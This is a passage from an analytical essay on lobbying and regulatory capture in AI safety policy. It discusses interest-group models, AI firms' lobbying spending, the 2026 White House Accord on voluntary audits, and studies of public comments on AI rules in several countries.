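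Goldberg and Maggi tested the tariff version of the model on American manufacturing, using 1983 data on non-tariff import barriers. The pattern broadly fitted the model, but they estimated that the government gave welfare a weight of about 0.98 and contributions about 0.02, so a = 49, as in the last row of the table. In an earlier version, Goldberg and Maggi (1997), the estimated weight on welfare was 50 to 88 times the weight on contributions. If officials treated AI developers as they treated manufacturers in 1983, contributions alone would hardly weaken an audit rule.

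The estimate covers one year of trade policy and uses only a rough measure of how restrictive the barriers were. It also leaves a discrepancy unexplained. According to *Empirical evidence on the Grossman-Helpman model*, the theory predicts that unorganised industries will do worse than under free trade, yet the industries that researchers classify as unorganised get protection. Researchers may have misclassified them, or politicians may look after unorganised people for reasons the model omits.

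Even if a were high, developers could still do harm through means other than contributions. Suppose they persuade officials that the audits will cost 8s² when the true cost is 4s². A government with no interest in contributions would then maximise 8s − 8s² and choose s = 0.5, the same value that a government with a = 1 chooses when it knows the true cost.

### What catastrophic risk adds

The public's benefit has been a known number so far, but for a catastrophic risk it is usually a guess. Suppose an AI disaster would cost each person the equivalent of $100,000. Audits that reduce its probability by 1 in 10,000 are worth $10 a person, or $3 billion for 300 million people. Audits that reduce it by 1 in a million are worth 10 cents a person, or $30 million in total, and a rule requiring them would be a bad one if it cost developers $1 billion. Experts whose estimates differ by this factor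 of 100 would therefore disagree about whether the public should want the rule. Developers may also be unsure of their costs, but they can at least estimate fees and delays from their own records.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes this imbalance in privacy law. One study it cites found that the EU's data-protection law reduced technology firms' profits by about 2.1 per cent, with a heavier burden on smaller firms. None of the studies it reviews measured a privacy benefit large enough to justify the cost, since such benefits do not appear in company accounts. Companies lobby against the costs they see in their accounts, but few people lobby for a benefit that nobody has measured. Accidents prevented by audits would be even harder to count than gains in privacy.

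The people who would benefit from AI safety rules also do not know who they are. People injured by a drug can find one another, hire a lawyer and testify. Before an AI catastrophe, there are no injured people to do this, and some of the eventual victims may not have been born. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* makes a similar point about future victims of gun violence. DeLong reports that Peter Schuck raised a related objection to Wilson's typology, asking what happens in the common situation where nobody knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed. A catastrophic risk might affect everyone, in which case it should interest every voter, but voters have little evidence to judge it by until something happens.

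Truman expected officials to avoid harming people who might organise in response. That restraint works only if people can trace the harm to an official's decision. A legislator who weakens an audit rule today may have left office long before an accident that stricter audits would have prevented, and nobody may be able to prove the link between the accident and the weaker rule.

Waiting for better evidence can also make AI rules harder to pass. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes a race between policymakers who are learning about the technology and an industry that is gaining political strength. He assumes that society will learn much of what it needs to know about AI's harms only through use. But wider use also makes the industry bigger, which lets it deliver more votes through its employees, money, spread across electoral districts and public sympathy. A policymaker may therefore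 be unable to pass the best rule by the time she knows what it is.

Callander gives no formula, but a small change to the stringency example illustrates the danger. Let the extra weight that developers get from being organised be w instead of 1, so that with an unorganised public the outcome is a/(w + a). At first w and a are both 1, so the rule is 0.5. Suppose experience then shows that the audits are worth twice as much as people thought, 16s instead of 8s. The best rule is now s = 2, and the government would choose s = 1 if w were still 1. But if w has meanwhile grown to 3, the outcome is 2a/(w + a), which is still 0.5 even though the public has learned that it needs a much stricter rule.

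The chapter offers reasoning and one example, the cryptocurrency industry, which Callander describes as the largest political contributor in the 2024 American election cycle. His mechanism may not operate at full strength, because a growing AI industry makes enemies among the professions it threatens and may lose public sympathy as its products spread. He also thinks the industry's political power does not have to grow as fast as its market power, and he bases his remedies on that gap.

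One remedy is to give a particular agency, ideally a new one, authority over AI before the industry grows strong, though Callander accepts that the industry might capture it. Another is to keep the sources of political power in separate companies, so that the firms with the most money are not also the ones with many employees and a popular message. Rival firms might then lobby against one another and reveal what they know about the technology as they do so. That would help officials deal with exaggerated cost claims, but only on questions where the companies disagree. It would not help in the audit example, where all five developers would have the same reason to overstate what audits cost.

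### Cases where diffuse interests win

The economist Gary Becker thought that competition among groups would limit the damage any of them could do. In *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983), he argued that as the deadweight cost of a policy rises, the winners have less reason to press for it and the losers have more reason to resist. Deadweight cost is the part of the losers' loss that the winners do not gain. *Simulating the Effects of Supply and Demand Elasticities* (2008) quotes his conclusion that policies that raise efficiency are more likely to be adopted than policies that lower it.

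In the campaign example, defeating the audit rule saves developers $1 billion and costs the public $3 billion. On Becker's argument, the rule should be harder to defeat than if the public stood to lose only $1 billion. But in his theory, influence also depends on how efficiently each group turns its resources into pressure. Citizens who cannot collect 3.3 cents each are very inefficient at this, and tripling their losses may do little to change that. The argument is more convincing when part of the loss falls on someone already organised, such as an insurer that would have to pay for accidents.

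A more direct challenge comes from history. In *Strength in Numbers*, Trumbull (2012) examined consumer protection, retail, credit, medicines and farming in several countries and found that weak interests quite often won. He argued that industry had less power over European farm policy and American drug policy than people commonly think. He concluded that a diffuse interest's main difficulty is persuading legislators that its aims are legitimate. Activists, regulators and some companies can ally around a wider public purpose, such as protection from harm, and so overcome objections from the rest of an industry.

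Resilience's *The logic of collective action* (2013) cites four reasons from Jonathan Rauch's review of the book why diffuse interests can still have influence. The public trusts diffuse groups more because they seem less selfish. People also act from ideology, and diffuse interests can ally with concentrated ones, as consumers do with exporters against trade barriers. Finally, officials may take up a cause before anyone organises around it. President Franklin Roosevelt's government started a federal pension programme before retired people thought of themselves as a political group, and the programme made them one. An audit law could similarly create a group of licensed auditors.

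Trumbull's cases are good evidence against the claim that concentrated interests always win, but they cannot show how often diffuse interests win, because issues on which nobody spoke up are unlikely to become case studies. A review in *Political Science Quarterly* accepted his main point but objected that he had misdescribed Olson, who never claimed that large groups do not form. According to the reviewer, Olson explained that successful groups either offer members selective benefits or are held together by ideology and social ties. On this reading, Trumbull's winners are compatible with Olson's theory as long as something other than the common benefit brought them together.

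Many groups organise with the help of outside money. For *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, Walker (1983) sent questionnaires to 913 national membership associations in 1980 and 1981 and received 564 usable replies. He found that a group's origins and survival depended even more on raising funds from outside its membership than on how its leaders attracted and kept members. A foundation can give $10 million without anyone having to collect 3.3 cents from every person, and philanthropists fund some AI safety organisations.

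Later research qualified the point about origins. *Public Interest Group Entrepreneurship and Theories of Group Mobilization* surveyed founders of public interest groups and found that most had not started their groups at a patron's request, and that independent founders mattered more. *Resources and Agendas* (2021) returns to Walker's finding that how an interest organises depends on whether it has existing members or access to patrons. Nurses who work with AI systems already have unions and professional bodies that could take up audits. Patients whom the same systems might one day injure have no organisation with members and dues, so they will probably depend on a founder or donor to decide what to ask for on their behalf.

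## Lobbying, expertise and regulatory capture

A developer can seek a weaker audit rule without paying for a public campaign. It can meet the officials writing the rule, supply the figures they work from, or hire their colleagues. Most of this is legal, and some of it helps the public, because officials often know less about AI models than the companies that build them. Contact between a company and an official therefore does not prove regulatory capture.

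### How influence reaches officials

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists 15 mechanisms by which companies can influence American AI policy. The table describes five common channels, using the hypothetical example of a company that wants a lighter audit rule.

| Channel | What goes in | What may come out | How an outsider could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
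| Meetings | Time, arguments, draft wording | A weaker clause | Compare meeting records with successive drafts and look for the company's wording |
| Technical information | Cost estimates, test results, staff to explain them | A threshold or deadline that rests on the company's figures | Check the estimates against later costs, or against a source with no stake |
| Agenda-setting | Reports, definitions, proposed measures of risk | Officials who discuss some dangers and overlook others | Trace which topics disappeared between the first consultation and the draft |
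| Movement of staff | Jobs for officials, or company staff in public posts | Leniency in hope of a job, or a company's assumptions inside an agency | Compare these officials' decisions with those of colleagues who had no such ties |
| Research funding | Grants, computing power, access to models | Fewer studies of awkward questions | Compare the topics and findings of researchers with and without company money |

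Lobbying meetings can be traced where governments publish records of them, but technical information is harder to check because the company may be the only source. In the earlier stringency example, an exaggerated cost estimate halved the stringency of the rule.

Agenda-setting may leave no trace, because an official who has never heard of a risk will not record a decision to ignore it. News coverage can help set the agenda. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius et al., 2026) cites an analysis of the New York Times' AI coverage in which technology companies supplied 67 per cent of the quotations and civil society 6 per cent. These figures show whose views readers encountered, but not whether the coverage changed any official's decision.

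Staff moves between government and AI companies can be hard to interpret. Cédric O, formerly France's secretary of state for digital affairs, became a shareholder in and adviser to the French AI developer Mistral. A company may hire a former official for their contacts or their expertise, and a government that needs AI engineers will find many of them at AI companies.

Funding also needs careful handling as evidence, because a grant by itself discredits neither companies nor their critics. Companies control much of the data and computing power that AI research requires, so a critic may depend on the firm she criticises. Critics have funders too. The Dublin laboratory that led the study by Birhane and colleagues receives grants from several foundations, including MacArthur and Luminate.

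### What would prove capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), wanted a stricter standard of proof than critics of industry usually apply. Someone who alleges capture should:

1. define the public interest in the matter, in terms that others can dispute;
2. show that policy moved away from that interest and towards what the industry wanted;
3. show that the industry acted to bring about the move, effectively enough to have plausibly caused it.

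Wei and colleagues adapt this test to AI. Their definition of capture excludes good rules that companies lobbied for, as well as bad rules that officials wrote without industry influence, though the bad rules are still failures.

A rule that matches a company's wishes is therefore weak evidence of capture. Suppose an agency proposes yearly audits, a developer asks for one every two years, and the agency adopts the two-year schedule. The developer may have shown that there were too few qualified auditors for yearly audits. Hospitals may have asked for the same change because they feared higher prices. Or the developer may have heard that the agency already planned to relent, and asked for what it knew it would get. The change would be capture only if yearly audits were better for the public and the developer's pressure caused the agency to drop them. Dated drafts and internal memos could help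 establish the cause, as could a comparison with a similar agency that had less contact with developers and kept yearly audits.

Defining the public interest is especially hard for AI safety. Two people may agree on who met whom and still disagree about whether regulators were captured, because their estimates of catastrophic risk differ. Wei and colleagues do not try to decide which outcomes serve the public interest, because people dispute the goals of AI regulation and some of those goals conflict.

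Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no rule, from weak capture, in which industry influence reduces a rule's benefits without eliminating them. In the stringency example, lobbying that halved audit strictness cut the net gain from $4 billion to $3 billion. That would be weak capture, and abolishing the rule in response would cost the public the remaining $3 billion.

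### Two studies of industry influence

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts from universities, government and civil society about what captured AI policy would look like and how companies were trying to get it. The experts worried mostly about missing or weak regulation, or about rules that overemphasize some goals. Among the companies' methods, agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in 9.

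These counts show what well-informed people outside the industry believed in 2024. They do not rank the mechanisms by strength, because experts may all notice an ineffective tactic and miss an effective one. They may also share the same mistakes if they follow the same news and attend the same meetings. Company lobbyists could have told the researchers which efforts failed.

Birhane and colleagues, a team from Trinity College Dublin, Edinburgh, Delft and Carnegie Mellon with one independent researcher, studied news reports instead. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 articles. They picked 25 of the articles at random from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters articles from the months around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Two team members labelled each article separately,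 then discussed their differences and kept the labels they agreed on.

They found 249 instances, with at least one in all but 11 articles. The most common categories were shaping public discussion and evading existing law. Just under half of the articles also contained an argument that the team thought served to justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

The numbers depend heavily on which articles the team read. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the forum but only 3 per cent of those from Reuters, and the movement of staff between government and companies appeared in 24 and 5 per cent respectively. The labels were also hard to apply. Before discussion, the two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had no mechanisms in common for 35.

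Even with perfect labels, a count of news reports would not measure lobbying's effect on rules. An article about a private meeting counts as an instance whether the official took the company's advice or ignored it. The total would rise if reporters became more interested in lobbying, even if companies did no more of it. Several mechanisms on the list, such as exaggerating what a technology can do or disregarding copyright law, can occur without any rule changing. Birhane and colleagues accept that their results cannot show how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their list is useful for deciding what to investigate, but each instance would still have to be proved separately to meet Carpenter and Moss's test.

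### What official disclosures show

American companies that lobby the federal government must report their lobbying spending every quarter. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives the three companies' spending for July to September 2026, a record quarter for each. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) gives OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending for the first half of the year, so the two articles together cover nine months for those companies.

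| Company | July to September 2026 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $2.15 million | $6.04 million |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | $5.64 million |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million | $3.75 million |

The quarter's filings total $5.79 million. The $7.5 million in Infobae's headline comes from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, and Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods. Nvidia reported under a definition from tax law and the other two under the lobbying statute, so the rows of the table are not strictly comparable.

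Newer AI companies' lobbying spending has clearly grown. Anthropic had only just registered to lobby in the third quarter of 2023, when it spent at least $50,000, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Older companies still spend more. Google regularly exceeds $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

These totals cover every subject a company lobbied on. Nvidia's filing included 6G networks and quantum computing, and Anthropic's included a bill on who pays for data centres' electricity. This also complicates comparisons with other groups. AARP, which represents older Americans, spent $3.9 million in the third quarter of 2023, more than Google did, but age discrimination by AI hiring tools was only one of its topics.

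The filings also do not show which side a company took on a bill. As Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out, a company that lists a bill may support some clauses and oppose others, and its spending does not show that its lobbying worked. Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that AI companies had tried and failed to get Congress to prohibit state regulation of AI. The filings also leave out research grants, most election spending, and the value of a chief executive's personal access to a president.

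The news publisher Table.Media used the EU's transparency register to count meetings in 2025 with the cabinets (private offices) of European Commissioners. Its analysis, summarised in The Good Lobby's *Who gets access to the EU Commission?* (2026), found that 69 per cent of the meetings were with business and 16 per cent with non-governmental organisations (NGOs). Individual companies had 40 per cent of the meetings and trade associations 29 per cent. The meetings covered all subjects, from farming to finance, so the figures do not measure AI lobbying.

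The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory studied the meetings of 13 European Commissioners involved in the drive to simplify EU law. The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda?* (2026) reports that 84 per cent of these meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 7.8 per cent were with civil society.

The shares change with the Commission's priorities. NGOs' 16 per cent was down from 22 per cent in Ursula von der Leyen's first term as Commission president, but Brussels Signal's *NGOs gained influence under von der Leyen while companies lost theirs* (2025) described an earlier rise from 15.9 per cent. It is also unclear what a fair share would be, because companies far outnumber NGOs, and officials may refuse what a lobbyist asks for in a meeting. A large imbalance is still a reason to check what officials did afterwards, especially on questions where only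 businesses had asked to meet them.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short statement of voluntary safety commitments. They signed it at a lunch with nearly two dozen technology executives (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). House Speaker Mike Johnson and cabinet officials also attended (Free Press Journal, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). Press accounts name only executives and officials among the guests.

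The first draft of the pledge seems to have come from the industry. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, cited an unnamed source who said Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began thinking about the idea at a state dinner the week before. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), relaying the same report, adds that he sat next to Johnson, then worked with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and sent a draft to other executives before the White House meeting.

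Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes an accord under which each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an independent outside auditor assesses them, and an independent board committee oversees the whole arrangement. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards.

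The accord's commitments are not legally enforceable. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and according to its text, it may make sense to turn the commitments into law later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The commitments became more definite on 3 December, when officials met the six companies. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives deadlines of the end of December for an internal team and an outside auditor, and the end of January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls. The board committees "will aim" to meet by the end of January too.

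The government has some informal leverage. PYMNTS reported that the government had halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model in June over cybersecurity concerns, so a company that ignored the accord might worry about its next launch. But that threat depends on what an administration wants at the time, and outsiders cannot use it.

The accord required little of either side. Several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already promised to use independent evaluators. With elections a few weeks away, the administration could respond to public alarm without writing new rules. In a poll that Eastland cites, more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter controls. The parties also disagreed about what they had signed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start",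 while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled.

Whether the accord is evidence of capture depends on what it is compared with. It is weaker than the Illinois audit law, which lets the state fine a developer that skips its audit. But it is a step towards scrutiny from the administration's earlier position, when officials distrusted the groups best placed to evaluate models. It also left the Illinois law in force. If Gold's source is right, there is good evidence that industry acted, but not yet that policy moved away from the public interest. The case for capture would be stronger if officials later used the accord to justify abandoning or overriding binding audits.

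### Weak rules, or rules against rivals

Critics of AI companies mostly fear that lobbying will leave safety rules too weak. Others fear that the largest developers will welcome strict rules because their rivals cannot afford to comply. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic statement of this idea, the economist George Stigler argued that established firms often seek regulation, such as licensing, to keep newcomers out.

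Suppose a mandatory audit costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 10 per cent for one with $50 million. If the small company closes and its customers bring the large one $20 million in extra profit, the large company gains $15 million from the rule, even if the audits never find a fault.

Exempting small companies reduces this danger. For a company at the Illinois law's revenue threshold of $500 million, a $5 million audit would cost 1 per cent of revenue. If a large developer supports audits but fights to extend them to small companies, its motive may be rivalry, but it may also believe that small companies can build dangerous models.

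A dispute in August 2026 showed how hard it can be to predict a safety measure's effect on competition. The White House and leading companies agreed on a voluntary scheme for the government to review powerful models for up to 30 days before release. The White House decided not to publish the terms. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that only a handful of companies were in the room. The scheme appeared to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some people thought this would help companies trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles. Others expected customers to prefer closed models that the government had approved.

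Capture could make the same rule too lax in one way and too strict in another. A large developer might prefer a rule that requires expensive paperwork but doesn't restrict risky conduct. Such a rule would be too weak to protect the public and too costly for small rivals. *Law Proofing the Future* cites Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) for three features that make AI prone to capture in general: rapid innovation, an industry that knows more than its regulators, and concentrated resources. None of these features indicates whether a captured rule will be too strict or too lax.

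Another worry is that companies use safety itself as an argument against oversight. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments, cites a paper by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge (2025) subtitled *How "AI Safety" is Leveraged Against Regulatory Oversight*. Signatories to the accord could use it this way by pointing to their voluntary audits whenever a legislature proposed compulsory ones. Voluntary audits might equally help legislators by showing which tests work.

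Accusations of capture can be a form of lobbying. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations by companies that stand to benefit from them. A developer that wants no audits has an incentive to describe audits as a plot by its larger rivals.

### What regulators need from companies

An agency that wrote an audit rule without talking to AI developers might require tests that reveal nothing, or miss dangers that engineers already know about. For this reason, Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable. They also recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, with non-industry funding, so that people outside the companies can check what companies report.

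Callander hopes that rival companies will reveal what they know, but this applies only where they disagree, as they do on some questions. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had pushed for government guardrails, while other technology leaders were content with a lighter approach. Small developers also object to arrangements that large ones accept.

If companies settle their differences in private first, officials can no longer check one company's claims against another's. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly on standards, which Crowell & Moring thinks may raise antitrust concerns, and OpenAI has lobbied on antitrust protection for sharing information between competitors. Companies could prevent accidents by warning one another about dangerous behaviour in their models, but if they also agreed on a common estimate of what audits cost, officials would lose a way to test it. An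 agency would do well to ask each company for its figures separately, before they meet.

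## Written comments: who submits them and what regulators do with them

When a company puts a cost estimate in a public comment on a proposed rule, rivals, customers and university researchers can read it and reply. Few outsiders can dispute an estimate that the company gives officials in private. People who have no lobbyist and couldn't get a meeting with an official can also comment.

### Proposed rules and requests for information

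Notice-and-comment rulemaking dates from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency opens a public file on its proposal, called a docket, where anyone can read the comments. It must answer the major criticisms and may not decide by counting comments for and against, so its staff sort them by the points they raise. If 4,000 people object to the cost of an audit rule and one engineer explains that the required test misses the danger, the staff have two objections to answer.

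The threat of a lawsuit gives comments much of their force. A court may send a rule back if the agency ignored an important objection, or if the final rule differs so much from the draft that nobody had a fair chance to comment on it. An agency that dislikes the engineer's objection still has to answer it, because a developer could later quote it to a judge.

In a request for information, an agency asks the public questions instead of publishing a draft rule. It does not have to reply to the answers or make a rule, and commenters usually have nothing to challenge in court if it ignores them.

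Some of the American government's largest consultations on AI have been requests for information. In 2025 the White House science office asked what should go into a national AI Action Plan and received 10,068 responses. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, lists 333 responses to another request, about the government's AI research strategy.

The split between the two kinds is hard to establish. Sarah Tran and three colleagues at the University of Washington collected 13,698 comments from 40 dockets at 10 agencies for *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, but they do not report how many of the dockets were proposed rules. Their collection seems to include the Action Plan responses, since they downloaded comments from NITRD. If so, nearly three-quarters of the comments came from that one request, and officials had no duty to answer those comments.

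### What commenters cite

Because an agency must consider every comment, a company can gain control over a decision by submitting thousands of pages of complex technical material. The agency has to work through the material because a court may fault it for missing something, while patients' groups and small firms lack the staff to read it and reply. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner (2010) called this advantage information capture.

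Tran's team looked for signs of information capture in AI policy. They searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, for eight terms such as "large language model" and got 208 results. They kept the 40 dockets strongly related to AI that had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. They then removed comments shorter than two pages, files without readable text, and copies from letter-writing campaigns, which left 2,664 comments. One pair of nearly identical comments came from an artist and the owner of a small animation business, who both objected to OpenAI and Google seeking exceptions to copyright law.

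The team used a language model to extract the citations and checked the results against comments they had labelled by hand. The model found between 81 and 90 per cent of the citations, depending on their format. The team then compared six types of commenter, holding comment length constant and allowing for differences between dockets and between organisations. The last column of the table below multiplies the estimate for a typical business comment in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* by each type's ratio.

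| Commenter | Citations relative to business | Expected citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |

The differences among the first four types were not statistically significant. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the business rate. The team suggests that companies and their associations may divide the work, with associations making the legal and regulatory case. If so, counting only company comments would understate what industry supplies.

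The team concluded that comments alone offer little support for the idea of information capture. Their results are good evidence that AI companies do not cite more sources per page than everyone else. But Wagner was concerned about volume, which a per-page comparison does not measure. A company that sends 60 pages may cite more sources in total than a charity that sends six, even if it cites fewer per page. Businesses also submitted more comments than any other group, with 709.

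A company can also burden an agency with its own cost data and test results, which need no citation. Tran's team analysed only the first attachment to each submission, so they would have missed any technical report submitted as a second attachment.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* takes its title from a distinction between experts who widen the options before officials and advocates who narrow them. It puts civil society organisations in the first group because they cited many kinds of source, and businesses in the second. That inference is weak because the data do not record which options a comment supported. A charity could cite 20 papers that all favour its own position. The paper also found that 38 commenters made 55 per cent of all the citations that organisations made to their own work. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society organisations and ten were businesses.

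The study cannot show whether any of this evidence affected a rule. Proving regulatory capture requires evidence that policy changed, and the study cannot provide it because many of the dockets have not led to a regulation.

The study also omits most of the individuals who submitted comments. Of the 10,452 comments that the team excluded as too short, 8,327 came from individuals. The ratio of 0.62 therefore describes only individuals who wrote at least two pages. The team excluded short comments because earlier research suggested that they rarely contain much substance, but as a result the study provides little information about what a typical citizen sends.

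### Three governments ask for views

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares consultations on AI in Australia, the United States and Colombia. Australia published a discussion paper on responsible AI in 2023. In early 2024 the United States requested comments on open-weight models, and in 2024 Colombia asked for comments on a draft national AI roadmap. None of the three consultations was about a proposed rule.

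| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | 5 weeks | 2 months | Just over a week |
| Written responses | 326 | 510, of which 447 public | 73 |
| From individuals | 74% | 36% | 1% |
| From companies and trade associations | 12% | 30% | 25% |
| From universities and research bodies | 8% | 15% | 58% |
| From non-profit organisations | 5% | 15% | 4% |

The Australian percentages cover the public submissions. The Colombian percentages are not strictly comparable, because the ministry asked respondents on its form which sector they worked in, so a professor writing for herself would probably be counted under academia.

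A tiny fraction of each country's population commented, which Aaronson and Moreno blame on poor publicity and difficult material. The American agency announced its request in speeches at Washington think tanks and in the Federal Register, and asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. Colombia's ministry did not attach the draft roadmap to its call for comments, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. Australia did more, holding roundtables and an online town hall that drew 345 people. Australians may also have been unusually interested because, during the consultation, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients.

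The governments' replies also differed. In its final report, the American agency said it had sought comments but did not show how they had influenced its conclusions. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure and content as the draft. The ministry told the researchers that its staff had analysed the comments and incorporated relevant contributions. In its interim response, Australia's government linked the concerns people had raised to planned measures and addressed particular submissions. It also set up a temporary expert group to advise on AI safeguards, and the group operated until September 2024.

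Aaronson and Moreno concluded that none of the three governments was truly responsive. That seems harsh on Australia, where a commenter could at least trace some requests to a decision. Comments may also have had an effect in the other two countries, but without an explanation, the people who wrote them cannot find out and have little reason to write again.

### The 10,068 responses to the AI Action Plan

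The Action Plan request drew far more interest, and the White House (2025) said the number of comments showed how deeply Americans cared about the future of AI. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, sorted all the responses with a language model and read 45 of them closely. They discarded 485 as off-topic, vague or unserious. Of the rest, 16 came from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from what they called civil society.

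The members of that last category are too varied to share a single view. They include individuals, universities, charities and governments, as well as trade associations and companies outside technology, such as PepsiCo and JPMorgan Chase. Carvão and colleagues describe civil society as wanting enforceable bias audits and legal redress, but they base this mainly on a few advocacy and academic groups among the 45 responses they read.

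The close reading of comments is more informative about companies. Most wanted public investment in energy and computing, and federal law that would override state AI laws. They disagreed about safety. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon emphasised speed, while Microsoft and IBM supported voluntary standards to build trust. Anthropic wanted the government to require tests if there was evidence that models posed critical national security risks. Venture capital firms were the most hostile to regulation. True Ventures, for instance, opposed making developers financially responsible for harm that others cause with their models.

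Many individuals wanted something else. In 463 responses that fitted only one of the study's categories, the main complaint was that AI companies had taken copyrighted work without permission. People also feared for their jobs and the environment, and some wanted AI development to stop. One discarded comment said that AI had "no place in the future of America". The researchers excluded it because it offered no constructive suggestion, but it does express a policy preference. Leaving such comments out of the count will make the public look more willing to negotiate over AI than it is.

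*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the topics in the responses with those in the finished plan. Individuals wrote largely about AI's effects on people's lives, while other groups wrote more about developing it. The plan mainly reflected private-sector concerns, such as security and development, and covered individuals' concerns less.

This pattern fits the view that business comments count for more but does not establish it. A plan could discuss security at length and still reject what companies wanted done about it. The administration had also chosen its aim before anyone commented. According to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, the plan was meant to set out the actions needed to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance". Officials who already agreed with the industry would have written a similar plan without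 reading the comments.

The plan did not bind anyone, but IAPP's *AI in every home* points out that the three executive orders accompanying it do bind federal agencies. They concern "woke AI" in government, faster permits for data centres, and exports of American AI technology. At least one company got something it wanted, since Amazon had asked for fewer permitting barriers. None of the orders dealt with copyright, and Congress had still not passed the law overriding state rules that most companies had requested.

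### What organisations told the European Commission

In 2020, the European Commission consulted the public on a White Paper that set out options for what became the AI Act. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 of the 1,216 responses. They left out responses from unidentified senders, from outside the EU and from 132 private citizens, so their results describe organisations only. Businesses and their associations sent 40 per cent of the 505, and non-governmental organisations sent 22 per cent.

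Respondents rated six worries about AI, such as discrimination and safety risks, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). They rated six possible legal requirements, such as record-keeping and human oversight, on the same scale. The table gives the estimated average rating for each type of organisation.

| Type of organisation | Concern about AI | Importance of mandatory requirements |
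|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than other respondents and wanted laxer rules, as Tallberg and colleagues had predicted. This gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. Businesses still rated mandatory requirements as important, which suggests more common ground than the American responses do.

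Some of that agreement may come from the questions asked. A company loses little by agreeing in principle that human oversight matters, and in 2020 it could not know what a legal duty to provide it would cost. Opposition was easier to see once there was a detailed text. In June 2023, when the European Parliament adopted its position on the Act, about 150 business executives signed an open letter calling for laxer regulation.

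Tallberg and colleagues measured what organisations wanted but did not test whether they got it. The final Act imposes duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems. But the Commission had already raised these ideas in its consultation, so their inclusion does not show that the responses had any effect. To find an effect, a researcher would need a case where the Commission changed its mind after reading the responses and had no other reason to do so.

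### Whether comments change rules

Research on other kinds of federal rule gives a better idea of what comments achieve, though the studies seem to conflict. Early studies found little evidence that business had disproportionate influence. But in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and found that agencies tended to change their rules in the direction business commenters wanted. They found no similar effect for other groups.

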